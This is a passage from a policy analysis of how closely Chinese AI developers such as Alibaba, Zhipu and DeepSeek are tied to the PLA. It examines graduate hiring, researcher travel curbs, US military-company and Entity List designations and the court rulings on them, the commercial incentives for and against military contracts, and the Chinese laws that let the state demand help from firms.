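Just under 30 percent of employed Seven Sons graduates go into defense. The other 70 percent, at least 23,000 people a year, take jobs outside the defense sector, and a Beihang graduate whose first job was at Moonshot belongs to this group. The 30 percent figure is therefore not the probability that such a graduate does military work.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the inference can be. Assume that:

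- private labs employ 1,000 researchers, 20 of whom do some military work;
- 10 of these 20 have a Seven Sons degree, compared with 98 (10 percent) of the other 980;
- 12 of the 20 have a current joint project with a defense laboratory, compared with 5 of the other 980, whose projects are purely civilian.

| What an investigator knows about a researcher | Researchers who do military work | Researchers who don't | Chance of military work |
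|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a private lab | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Has a Seven Sons degree | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Has a current joint project with a defense laboratory | 12 | 5 | 71% |

A Seven Sons degree raises the chance that someone is doing military work from 2 percent to 9 percent. But an investigator who accused everyone with the degree would be wrong about nine times out of ten and would miss half of the people doing military work. Under these assumptions, the joint project is much stronger evidence because few people have one unless they do military work.

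The result also depends on how many of the researchers do military work, which outsiders don't know. If 100 of the 1,000 did and the degree rates stayed the same, a Seven Sons graduate would have a 36 percent chance of doing military work.

Hiring graduates of a military-linked university does not by itself show that a lab works for the PLA. The Washington Examiner reported in *This university wants to use AI to boost China's military* (2024) that Tsinghua announced in 2018 that it would use AI to strengthen China's military, and that OpenAI has since hired dozens of its graduates. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that OpenAI works for the PLA. Murphy advises universities considering a Chinese partner to examine the particular project, people and field of study, and the same approach makes sense for judging a lab's employees.

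### Travel limits on AI researchers

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval to travel abroad. The controls started at DeepSeek earlier in the year, and companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. China had previously applied such limits mainly to executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

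By late September the restrictions also covered founders of well-known startups, and the spouses and children of some researchers and executives needed permission even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, noted that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear how many families the rules covered. All of the reports rely on anonymous sources.

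A regulation that took effect on September 15 allows the commerce ministry and other agencies to stop citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) limits several other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing but can withhold the notice if it might affect national security.

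The regulation does not seem to be the basis for collecting passports. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that it adds no general requirement to get approval to leave the country. The regulation provides for bans on people who have broken a rule, whereas the reported controls apply to researchers who have done nothing wrong. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, considers the new powers broad and thinks outsiders will learn how China uses them only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

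These controls weaken one argument for nationalization, because officials who fear that researchers will take valuable knowledge to the United States can keep them in China without buying DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's most restrictive scenario also has researchers surrendering their passports, but only those on government projects, whereas the real controls applied first to people at commercial labs. Keeping researchers in the country doesn't put them to work for the PLA. A DeepSeek engineer who can't attend a conference abroad still works for DeepSeek, on projects that DeepSeek chooses.

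The travel controls could also drive away the people Beijing wants to keep. Newtalk relays Bloomberg's warning that some engineers may have to decide early in their careers whether to work in sensitive fields in China or move abroad. In the Hoover researchers' 2026 update, 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors with international careers had ended up in China. If that share falls in later papers, the travel controls may be one reason.

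## US military-company designations and the evidence behind them

The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Baidu as "Chinese military companies", and the Commerce Department restricts exports to Zhipu because of its alleged part in China's military modernization. These listings do not confirm that the companies work for the PLA, because the legal tests are much broader than that. The Pentagon's published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu do not mention the PLA.

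### How the two lists work

The Pentagon's list takes its name from section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. The Secretary of Defense has to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and publish their names at least once a year. A company qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- The PLA or another specified Chinese body owns or controls it, or it is affiliated with such a body or acts on its behalf.
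- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry.

The first condition originally covered only the PLA and other organizations under the Central Military Commission, according to the text quoted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., LTD. v. Dep't of Def* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In December 2024 Congress added the police, the Ministry of State Security and several agencies outside the armed forces. The two that matter most for technology companies are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates their industry, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's companies. Congress also added the words "affiliated with", which it defined as "in close formal or informal association".

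The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that a listing is not a sanction, and American companies can still trade with a listed company. But the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies since June 30, 2026. From June 30, 2027, it also cannot buy goods or services that include a listed company's products from other sellers, with an exception for components, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Another rule bars the Pentagon from contracting with any company whose lobbyists also work for a listed one.

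Exporters need a license to send American technology to foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organization if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the organization has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Military work is one reason for adding a company, but iFlytek, for example, was added over alleged surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

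Neither list stops anyone from using a company's models. Airbnb can legally keep running Qwen, and an American can download Zhipu's weights.

### Who counts as a "contributor"

The legal definition of a "military-civil fusion contributor" has several parts, and a company needs to meet only one of them. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which contains the June 2026 list, relies on four:

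- **State support:** The company "knowingly received assistance from the Government of China" through science, technology or industrial programs that are related to military planning or serve its objectives.
- **Affiliation:** It is affiliated with MIIT, SASAC, the agency that oversees weapons research, the Ministry of State Security or the PLA.
- **Location:** It "resides in or is affiliated with a military-civil fusion enterprise zone".
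- **License:** It has received a military production license.

A company can meet most of these criteria without doing any weapons work. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is on the list solely because the Chinese government named it a "Little Giant", a title for specialized smaller companies, and a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers of a particular product. Six companies in the June notice qualified partly because of their location, but none qualified for that reason alone.

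The Pentagon added 17 parent companies to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. In its published reasons, it cited an affiliation with the PLA for only five of them: the screen maker BOE, the router maker TP-Link, the sensor maker RoboSense, and the biotechnology companies Novogene and WuXi AppTec. For the other 12, it cited ties to MIIT or SASAC, state awards, or location.

Unitree is one of the 12. The Pentagon cited its indirect ownership by SASAC, its indirect affiliation with SASAC and its "Little Giant" award, but not the PLA's use of its robot dogs, which may have been harder to document. The published reasons are therefore a poor guide to why American officials worry about a company and to what it does for the military.

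It is also unclear whether a company must make a real contribution to China's defense industry to count as a "contributor." In 2025 a district court held that the Pentagon must show such a contribution in addition to one of the listed ties, but an appeals court left the question open in August 2026. If the district court was right, the Pentagon's explanation that Alibaba is a contributor "because it is affiliated with MIIT" is incomplete, since it doesn't show a contribution. The Pentagon could still rely on the first condition, under which an affiliation with SASAC is enough by itself.

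### How Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu joined the list

The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent called this "a mistake", according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. In its October letter to Congress about Alibaba, the Pentagon also proposed adding Baidu and several other companies.

On February 13, 2026, the government posted a new list that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it about an hour later at the Pentagon's request. The withdrawn version had apparently dropped two large memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which were back on the list in June. The Pentagon gave no reason for the withdrawal, so it is unclear whether officials were correcting a mistake, had changed their minds about the evidence, or were concerned about relations with Beijing.

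The final list came out on June 8, a few weeks after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. Its 65 additions were the 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed. This brought the total to 188, compared with 20 under an earlier law a few years before, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026).

The Pentagon also removed ten companies because it determined that they did not operate in the United States. A company can therefore leave the list, or stay off it, while working closely with the PLA.

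The Pentagon's published reasons for designating the AI companies are very short. The entries for Alibaba, Baidu and the facial recognition company SenseTime are identical, listing each as "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and affiliated with MIIT. The only reason listed for Tencent is that it is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". The Pentagon does not describe these affiliations, and none of the four entries mentions an AI model, a contract or a military unit.

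### Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

Zhipu is on the Entity List but not the 1260H list. The Commerce Department added it and several subsidiaries in January 2025, stating that they advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. This accusation is more relevant than any in Alibaba's 1260H entry because it directly concerns AI and the military. But the department published no evidence for it, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The House committees' allegation about visits from a PLA cyber unit came almost two years later. It could support the original decision, but it does not show what the department knew in January 2025.

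DeepSeek is not on the June 2026 Pentagon list, and the Commerce Department had not announced its addition to the Entity List by early December. Reuters (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but the government had not published the listing. Listings for many other companies were also pending. The government might have delayed them to protect the trade truce with Beijing.

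The committee's reason for approving DeepSeek's listing is not public either. Reuters cites the State Department official's earlier allegations that DeepSeek had supported China's military and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Either allegation could be grounds for a listing, so the approval doesn't confirm that DeepSeek supported the military.

On November 24, 2026, the Commerce Department added one of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiaries to the Entity List, along with six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore business suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), officials saw a significant risk that the seven would divert advanced AI chips to unauthorized users. Those users could include the PLA, but they could also be civilian data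 centers that cannot legally buy the chips.

Moonshot and MiniMax are not on the 1260H list, and there is no sign that either is on the Entity List.

| Developer | 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes, since June 2026 | One Singapore subsidiary, since November 2026 |
| Zhipu | No | Yes, since January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | Approved in 2025 but apparently not published |
| Moonshot | No | No sign of a listing |
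| MiniMax | No | No sign of a listing |

The table is a poor way to rank these companies by their closeness to the PLA. DeepSeek is not on the 1260H list, even though PLA units request its models by name more often than any other company's. Its new shareholders could change its status. The Pentagon describes two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, as "directly owned and controlled by SASAC". Tencent and CATL are on the list as well. The Pentagon might now be able to call DeepSeek "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and add it at the next update, even without new evidence about its dealings with the military.

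### What happened when companies sued

The phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case in March 2021, when a judge blocked its listing under the older law. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. The judge wrote that the Pentagon's errors "do not inspire confidence in the fastidiousness of the agency's decision-making process". Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

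For a while the government did better in court under section 1260H. In July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, and in September it upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. After the DJI ruling, the law firm White & Case advised companies that they could still sue but would need a strong factual record, because courts defer heavily to the government on national security.

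Then the Pentagon suffered three setbacks in twelve days in August 2026.

#### WuXi AppTec

*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the best look at the evidence behind a listing. The Pentagon publicly justified listing WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, in a single sentence. It claimed that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the PLA and the agency that oversees weapons research. The lawsuit brought out the internal report behind that sentence, and the judge found that all three claims relied on misread sources.

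A fund run by AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, had put 5.32 percent of its money into WuXi shares, and the Pentagon mistook this for a 5.32 percent stake in WuXi. By WuXi's calculation, the fund held about $200,000 of stock, or 0.001 percent of the company. A 5.32 percent stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

The other two claims came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon wrote that WuXi had received approval for studies with hospitals linked to the PLA and to five universities, including Peking University. But drug companies had applied for the approvals, and the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The only evidence of a PLA affiliation was one such study, a trial at the PLA General Hospital for which the Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied. The judge pointed out that the University of Michigan had applied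 for one of the studies at a Peking University hospital, so the Pentagon's reasoning could also make Michigan a Chinese military company.

The same approach could tie almost any leading Chinese AI lab to the weapons agency. For example, many of DeepSeek's researchers studied or worked at Peking University, which is a closer connection than testing samples for a drug company.

The judge suspended WuXi's listing while the case continues, but did not find that the company is harmless. The Pentagon can list WuXi again if it describes its evidence accurately and explains why the law applies.

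#### DJI

A week later, an appeals court partly upheld the Pentagon's case against DJI. Writing for the court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) accepted that DJI had knowingly received state assistance. The evidence was a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that can bring tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan (about $750,000 to $2.2 million).

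DJI was one of 1,636 companies with this status in 2020. It argued that the article showed only that it was eligible for the benefits, but the court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them. DJI also named Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan as other technology centers whose products have military applications. The court replied that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. This may be sensible law, but a finding of state assistance therefore does little to distinguish DJI from hundreds of other companies.

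The Pentagon also found that DJI contributes to China's defense industry, but its reasons remain secret. The public version of its report has a heading on the subject with everything under it blacked out. A lower court had relied instead on arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. The appeals court ruled that judges cannot do this, because the Pentagon may have had different reasons. It sent the question back to the lower court, which may look at the classified version.

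#### Hesai

Hesai won on procedural grounds. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond before making a final decision. The Pentagon had argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new entities. The court left room for exceptions in particular cases but found the argument unconvincing here because Hesai had already been on the list for months.

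The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon repeats the process, and it did not decide whether the evidence was good enough. If the Pentagon follows the ruling in future cases, companies should be able to point out mistakes like the one about WuXi's shares before the list comes out.

### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued in a federal court in California on June 23, 2026, challenging both its place on the list and the ban on sharing lobbyists with Pentagon contractors. So far, the court has ruled only on the lobbyist ban.

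All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists had dropped the company by the time the lobbying ban took effect. On July 5, Judge Eumi Lee ordered the Pentagon not to apply the ban to Alibaba while she considered whether it was constitutional. The Pentagon had agreed to a temporary arrangement but maintained that the ban was lawful. The order did not settle Alibaba's challenge to its listing (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba wins reprieve on US lobbying after Pentagon blacklisted companies*).

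On October 26 Lee granted a preliminary injunction that keeps the ban from being used against Alibaba's lobbyists and their other clients while the case continues. Alibaba remains on the list (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026), and the court will decide separately whether to remove it (Morningstar, *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*, 2026).

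The injunction is not evidence that Alibaba lacks military ties, because Alibaba argued that the ban violates its freedom of speech. It could win that argument even if it sold AI to the PLA. Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD have made a similar argument in their lawsuit.

The August rulings may help Alibaba with the undecided part of its case. They concern the same law, though they came from courts in Washington and do not bind a judge in California. As with WuXi, the Pentagon alleges an indirect affiliation without explaining it. But Alibaba is a much larger company with many more connections to the state, and the Pentagon may have better evidence of them.

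### The case for a broad test

Members of Congress want a broad test because they are deciding whom the Pentagon should do business with, and a customer doesn't need proof of wrongdoing to choose another supplier. In a letter urging the Pentagon to add more companies to its list, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that American taxpayers should not fund China's military industry or its security services. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, and Elise Stefanik of the House intelligence committee argued similarly for strict enforcement of the lobbying ban, saying that Pentagon contractors should avoid lobbyists who also serve companies that carry out the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions.

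Experience with a narrower test also supports this view. The first version of the test, in 1998, mainly covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled. By 2004 Congress had concluded that this test missed "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization". Military-civil fusion makes this problem worse, because it draws on companies the PLA does not own. Because so much military contracting is classified, the Pentagon would probably miss many of the companies that do weapons work if it had to prove that they do it.

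The argument is strongest when a listing has only minor consequences. The law began as little more than a reporting requirement, but Congress has kept adding restrictions to it and has asked the president to report on whether any listed companies should go on a Treasury Department list that would bar Americans from trading their shares. Mistakes do more harm as the penalties grow. The judge in WuXi's case agreed that the government has a serious interest in keeping foreign influence out of defense supply chains, but thought the public also has an interest in an accurate list.

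A broad test can be reasonable for the Pentagon's own purchasing but still provide weak evidence about the PLA. An American official might object to Alibaba running a military base's cloud service because Beijing could later pressure the company. That concern would make sense even if the PLA had never bought anything from Alibaba.

### Listings as evidence of military access

The 1260H list includes some companies that supply the PLA. The entry for JOUAV, the drone maker in the CSET data, describes it as "directly affiliated" with the PLA. But the list omits iFlytek Digital and PIESAT, two other leading private suppliers, even though it includes solar panel makers. One possible reason for the omissions is that the Pentagon can list only companies with some business in the United States.

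A 1260H listing shows that the Pentagon believed a company met the legal test. In Alibaba's case, the published reasons do not establish any of the five levels of access. Its alleged affiliations are with SASAC and MIIT, and even a close affiliation with either would not necessarily give the PLA anything. Tencent's alleged affiliation with the PLA is more relevant, but the Pentagon used the same words about WuXi based on one drug trial. Zhipu's Entity List placement comes closest to an official finding that a developer's AI research helps the military, but it does not show whether the PLA has Zhipu's unreleased models or only those that anyone can download.

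The government may have stronger evidence that it cannot publish. The Pentagon sends Congress a classified version of its list, and the White House memo on Alibaba reportedly drew on secret intelligence. But a weak public explanation does not necessarily mean that good secret evidence exists. In WuXi's case, the Pentagon did not identify any classified intelligence, and its internal report was no better than the sentence it had published.

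Alibaba's lawsuit could reveal more of the evidence. WuXi first saw parts of the report on the company after it sued, when the government had to produce its records. The Pentagon may have to produce its records on Alibaba too, which would show whether "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" refers to a few shares in a fund or to something that matters for Qwen. However, the law allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the evidence that bears most directly on the PLA could stay secret even if Alibaba loses.

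## Why private AI firms avoid or accept military work

An ordinary PLA contract is worth very little to a developer like Alibaba or Zhipu, and the company could lose foreign customers, investors and access to American technology by accepting one. But these developers depend on Beijing's goodwill, and supplying the military may be one way to gain it. Integrators have much less foreign business to protect, so they can take contracts that developers would rather avoid.

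### What a contract is worth

The private firms in the CSET data received an average of about 1.2 million yuan ($170,000) per military AI contract. One such contract would have added 0.4 percent to Zhipu's 2024 revenue, which was 312.4 million yuan (about $43 million) according to its December 2025 Hong Kong prospectus (available in English from saranormous). Zhipu's operations used 2.24 billion yuan of cash that year, and the contract would have covered about five hours of that.

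Winning more contracts would not have helped Zhipu much. The private firms that won at least two contracts in 2023 and 2024 together received about $50 million a year in disclosed payments. If Zhipu had won all those contracts, its revenue would have more than doubled, but the payments would have covered only about a sixth of the cash it was using.

Still, 1.2 million yuan is a large sale by Zhipu's standards. From 2022 to June 2025, the company's revenue came to less than 90,000 yuan for each of its more than 8,000 institutional customers. Its sales staff would probably welcome the PLA as a client, even if its lawyers would not.

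Baidu lost $4.6 billion in market value in a day over a mistaken report that it was connected to a PLA laboratory. That is about 27,000 times the value of the average military contract. If taking a contract raised the chance of such a loss by one in 27,000, the expected loss to shareholders would equal the whole payment. The comparison is rough, since a share price can recover and a contract can lead to others, but it shows why a large public company might refuse small military jobs.

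### What a developer could lose

The effect on foreign investment is easiest to see by comparing Zhipu and MiniMax, which prepared Hong Kong stock offerings at about the same time under the same American rules. The US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies that are not yet publicly traded. MiniMax expected that American buyers would probably only have to notify the Treasury. Zhipu's lawyers concluded that Americans could not buy shares in its offering, because the company was on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Americans could buy Zhipu's shares once trading began.

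Foreign customers and investors matter more to some developers than to others. MiniMax describes itself to investors as a "global" AI company, and Alibaba sells cloud services abroad. DeepSeek raised its latest funding mainly from Chinese investors, so it has less to fear from foreign shareholders, though it still wants advanced chips.

A military connection could also make hiring harder. Zhipu finds some of its researchers through joint laboratories with universities around the world, and it warns in its prospectus that these partners might not renew their agreements. Zhipu does not mention military work as a possible reason, but a foreign university could easily object to such work.

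Zhipu and MiniMax warn investors that other people's misuse of their technology could damage the companies' reputations. The PLA's use of a free model may therefore harm its developer's reputation even if the developer never sold the PLA anything. Neither company promises in these warnings to turn away military customers.

### What it could gain

The best commercial reason to accept a small military contract is the chance of a larger one. A supplier that does well may get into the PLA's closed competitions, where profits are reportedly higher. But the military can be a difficult customer. An anonymous employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained of the military's strict cost controls and long purchasing process, according to a summary of a South China Morning Post story by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's publication. This is only one person's complaint, but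 it fits PIESAT's experience of waiting more than a year for payment from state customers.

Political favor could be worth much more to a firm than a military contract. A developer may need a state investor, a share of scarce domestic chips, or permission to list its stock. The integrator 100 Trust says Xi Jinping has reviewed its products three times.

A developer can please the Chinese government without working for the PLA. It can help city governments, make its models run on Huawei chips or accept money from state funds. Zhipu receives grants from local governments, and a fund controlled by Beijing's city government agreed in advance to buy shares in Zhipu's stock offering. Nothing in the prospectus ties either to military work. If civilian cooperation earns enough goodwill, a developer has little reason to take on the extra risk of military work.

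### Reluctance or concealment?

The denials by Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree that they work for the PLA are weak evidence of reluctance, because a company hiding its military work would also deny it. The denials do show that all three companies think a military reputation would hurt them.

The wording of a denial can help a little in judging a firm's military ties. Baidu's denial did not exclude sales of standard products, and Unitree's claim to be a civilian company did not rule out the military-linked funding it later acknowledged.

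Alibaba's denial deserves somewhat more weight because the company followed it with a lawsuit. A company with a lot to hide would have reason to avoid a case that might make the government's evidence public. But Alibaba may be confident that any secret evidence will stay secret, or may think its American business is valuable enough to be worth the risk.

Terms of use are also a poor test of whether a firm is willing to do military work. DeepSeek's license for the original version of V3, released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license with no such restriction. DeepSeek may have wanted a license that programmers already knew and trusted. The old ban would have been as hard to enforce as Meta's, so dropping it made little practical difference to the PLA.

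Better evidence of reluctance would be a company giving up business to avoid military work, for example by declining an invitation to bid or by no longer selling to an integrator after learning that the integrator supplied the PLA. Companies rarely publicize such decisions, and Chinese companies would have good reason not to, since refusing to help the military could look disloyal. A confidential survey of former sales staff and engineers might uncover some cases.

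### Do sanctions deter?

The Pentagon's published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies are their affiliations with two civilian government bodies, so refusing PLA contracts might not have kept either of them off the list. Executives at other companies may conclude that avoiding military work offers little protection, which would make the list a weaker deterrent.

A company already on a list also has less to lose from military work, but it usually still has something to lose. Zhipu, for example, rents much of its computing power from Chinese cloud companies, and the prospectus warns that Washington could extend its restrictions to cloud services. Alibaba could still face limits on trading in its shares. A company that hopes to get off a list has another reason to be careful.

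Zhipu is the best test among the developers because its prospectus has figures from before and after January 16, 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs the Entity List, added the company to it. Zhipu immediately responded that the decision would "not materially affect" its business, in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025). MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted instead that the listing would hurt business confidence and work with foreign partners.

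| Zhipu | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 44.9 million yuan (January–June 2024) | 190.9 million yuan (January–June 2025) |
| Foreign revenue from installing models | 1.5 million yuan (all of 2024) | 18.8 million yuan (January–June 2025) |
| Government grants recorded as deferred income | 34.8 million yuan (2024) | 36.2 million yuan (January–June 2025) |

So far the figures support Zhipu's prediction. Its revenue more than quadrupled, and its foreign revenue also rose, although a single Malaysian telecommunications company paid 17.9 million of the 18.8 million yuan. According to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised it, the company then raised about HK$4.35 billion in its January 2026 stock offering, even though Americans could not take part. Zhipu might have done better without the listing. The trend in grants is unclear, because the figures could be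 either new grants in each period or a running balance.

The damage was limited partly because Zhipu already had trouble getting the best American hardware. Earlier bans on selling advanced chips to China applied whether or not a company was on the Entity List (TechCentral, 2025). Washington had therefore already imposed much of the strongest penalty it could threaten before it accused Zhipu of helping the military.

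These figures measure how much the penalty hurt Zhipu but don't show whether it changed its dealings with the PLA. A PLA unit had asked for Zhipu's models in October 2024, three months before the listing. Well after the listing, the House committees alleged visits by people linked to a PLA cyber unit. If the allegation is true, the listing did not end Zhipu's contact with the military, but no published evidence shows how much contact there was before.

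The speech recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its subsidiary iFlytek Digital two years after being placed on the Entity List. iFlytek Digital later became the top private supplier in the CSET data. The sale may have been meant to move military business away from a parent company with more to lose, or it may have been unrelated to sanctions. Either way, the listing did not keep the former subsidiary out of the military market.

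A proper test would count each company's military contracts for two years before and after it was put on a list, then compare the change with that at similar companies that were not listed. The CSET data end in December 2024, just before Zhipu was put on a list, so adding the 2025 and 2026 notices would make this test possible. The test would still miss classified work and sales through integrators.

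### Could chip controls push companies toward the PLA?

American controls may even encourage some companies to do military work. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a reprint of a Diplomat article by the policy analyst Charles Sun, makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Export controls make Nvidia's chips hard to obtain.
2. Chinese companies turn to domestic hardware, mainly Huawei's, and become more dependent on the state for computing power.
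3. They want to show the state that they are politically reliable.
4. A PLA contract is one of the most visible ways to do so.

Sun calls this an "export control paradox". He adds that freely available models such as DeepSeek's have made fast installation more valuable than owning a model. He therefore expects the repeat winners to be companies that depend on state-controlled computing and can install and adapt a model quickly.

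100 Trust, his main example, fits this description. It has 266 employees and advertises its "domestically produced core components". But domestic computers are its main business, so it might well have used Huawei's hardware even without American controls. Many PLA tenders also require Chinese technology, so a company may advertise Huawei chips because the customer asked for them.

Sun also overstates how far private companies have taken over military AI work. He writes that they are doing "most of the delivering", but in the CSET data they won only about a quarter of the disclosed money that went to repeat winners. He also says Cheung and Lau's study found hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, when it reports dozens.

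The first two steps of the argument are more convincing than the last two when applied to developers. A developer that can't buy enough Nvidia chips becomes more dependent on Huawei and on whoever decides which customers Huawei serves first. This gives Beijing leverage, but Beijing might use it to ask for better civilian models or lower prices. To support the full argument, researchers would need to show that companies bid for more PLA work after losing access to American chips, and that companies with plenty of chips did not.

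### Integrators take the contracts

Open-weight models let a developer and the PLA avoid most of this problem. The developer publishes a model, which attracts programmers and paying customers around the world, and an integrator takes the PLA contract. The developer gives up a small payment but can truthfully say that it has no military customer. The PLA gets a good model from a supplier that has little reason to worry about how the US government will respond.

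Many of these suppliers can sell to both civilian and military customers. Defense One (2025) describes the small private firms in the CSET study as marketing commercial technology that also has military uses. For example, JOUAV's drones and software could help a fishing crew find other ships at night, or turn their boat into a scout for the navy.

Zhipu's accounts show how the arrangement could work even when the developer is paid. In 2024 about 85 percent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, the kind of local deployment that a closed military network needs. Three of its five largest customers were IT service companies, both in 2024 and in the first half of 2025. The prospectus does not name them, and there is no evidence that any of them supplies the PLA. But if one did install Zhipu's model for a military unit, Zhipu would record the sale as ordinary business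 with an IT company.

Sanctions on developers can do little when integrators hold the PLA contracts, because a developer such as DeepSeek can't give up a contract that belongs to another company. Sun points out that the integrators are usually too obscure to be on American blacklists. He also thinks the owner of a small blacklisted company can close it and start again with the same team under a new name.

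Starting again may be harder than he suggests, at least for a PLA supplier. The new company would be too young for many military tenders and would need its own clearance for classified work. But an American blacklisting may not hurt an integrator enough to make it start again if it sells only in China and uses only Chinese hardware.

The PLA can punish an integrator much more effectively. On February 8, 2026, it banned 100 Trust from all military purchasing for a year because the company submitted false documents in a bid. The penalty also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid. Sun sees the case as a sign that the PLA wants more AI than qualified suppliers can deliver. One case can't show how common such fraud is, but the PLA takes a risk when it relies on small companies to make someone else's model work.

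An integrator cannot supply DeepSeek's next model early or send over the engineers who trained it. The PLA has to ask DeepSeek for those, and its managers would have to weigh Beijing's goodwill against the consequences of being found out.

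## What Chinese law lets the military demand from private firms

If DeepSeek's managers refused a PLA request, the PLA would need a legal power or some other leverage to make them comply. Chinese law imposes many duties to help the state, but in peacetime they are vague, and the clearest powers belong to the police and intelligence agencies. The state's powers become much broader once it orders mobilization, which it can do without a war.

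| Law | Who may invoke it | When | What it covers | Model weights? | Research effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Articles 7 and 14 | Civilian, police and military intelligence agencies | Any time | "Necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | Plausibly, for intelligence work | Arguably |
| National Security Law (2015), Article 77 | State security, police and "relevant military organs" | Any time | "Necessary" support and assistance | Arguably | Arguably |
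| Data Security Law (2021), Article 35 | Police and state security | Any time | Data | Yes | No |
| National Defense Law (revised 2020), Articles 51 and 56 | The state, for seizing property; no specified body for general assistance | Seizure only for mobilization | Equipment, premises and other property; help for the armed forces | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (2010, revised 2026) | Governments, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission | Mostly after mobilization | Property, staff, technology, software and data | Yes, in some cases | Yes, in some cases |

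### The dispute over the Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Under Article 14, an intelligence agency may require an organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to an English summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site.

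The PLA's own intelligence bodies can use this power, because Article 5 counts them among the state's intelligence agencies. Article 3 puts them under the Central Military Commission, and according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, nobody outside the commission directs them. A PLA signals intelligence bureau could therefore ask Zhipu for help with a translation model, but a supply depot could not use this law to ask for a model to track spare parts.

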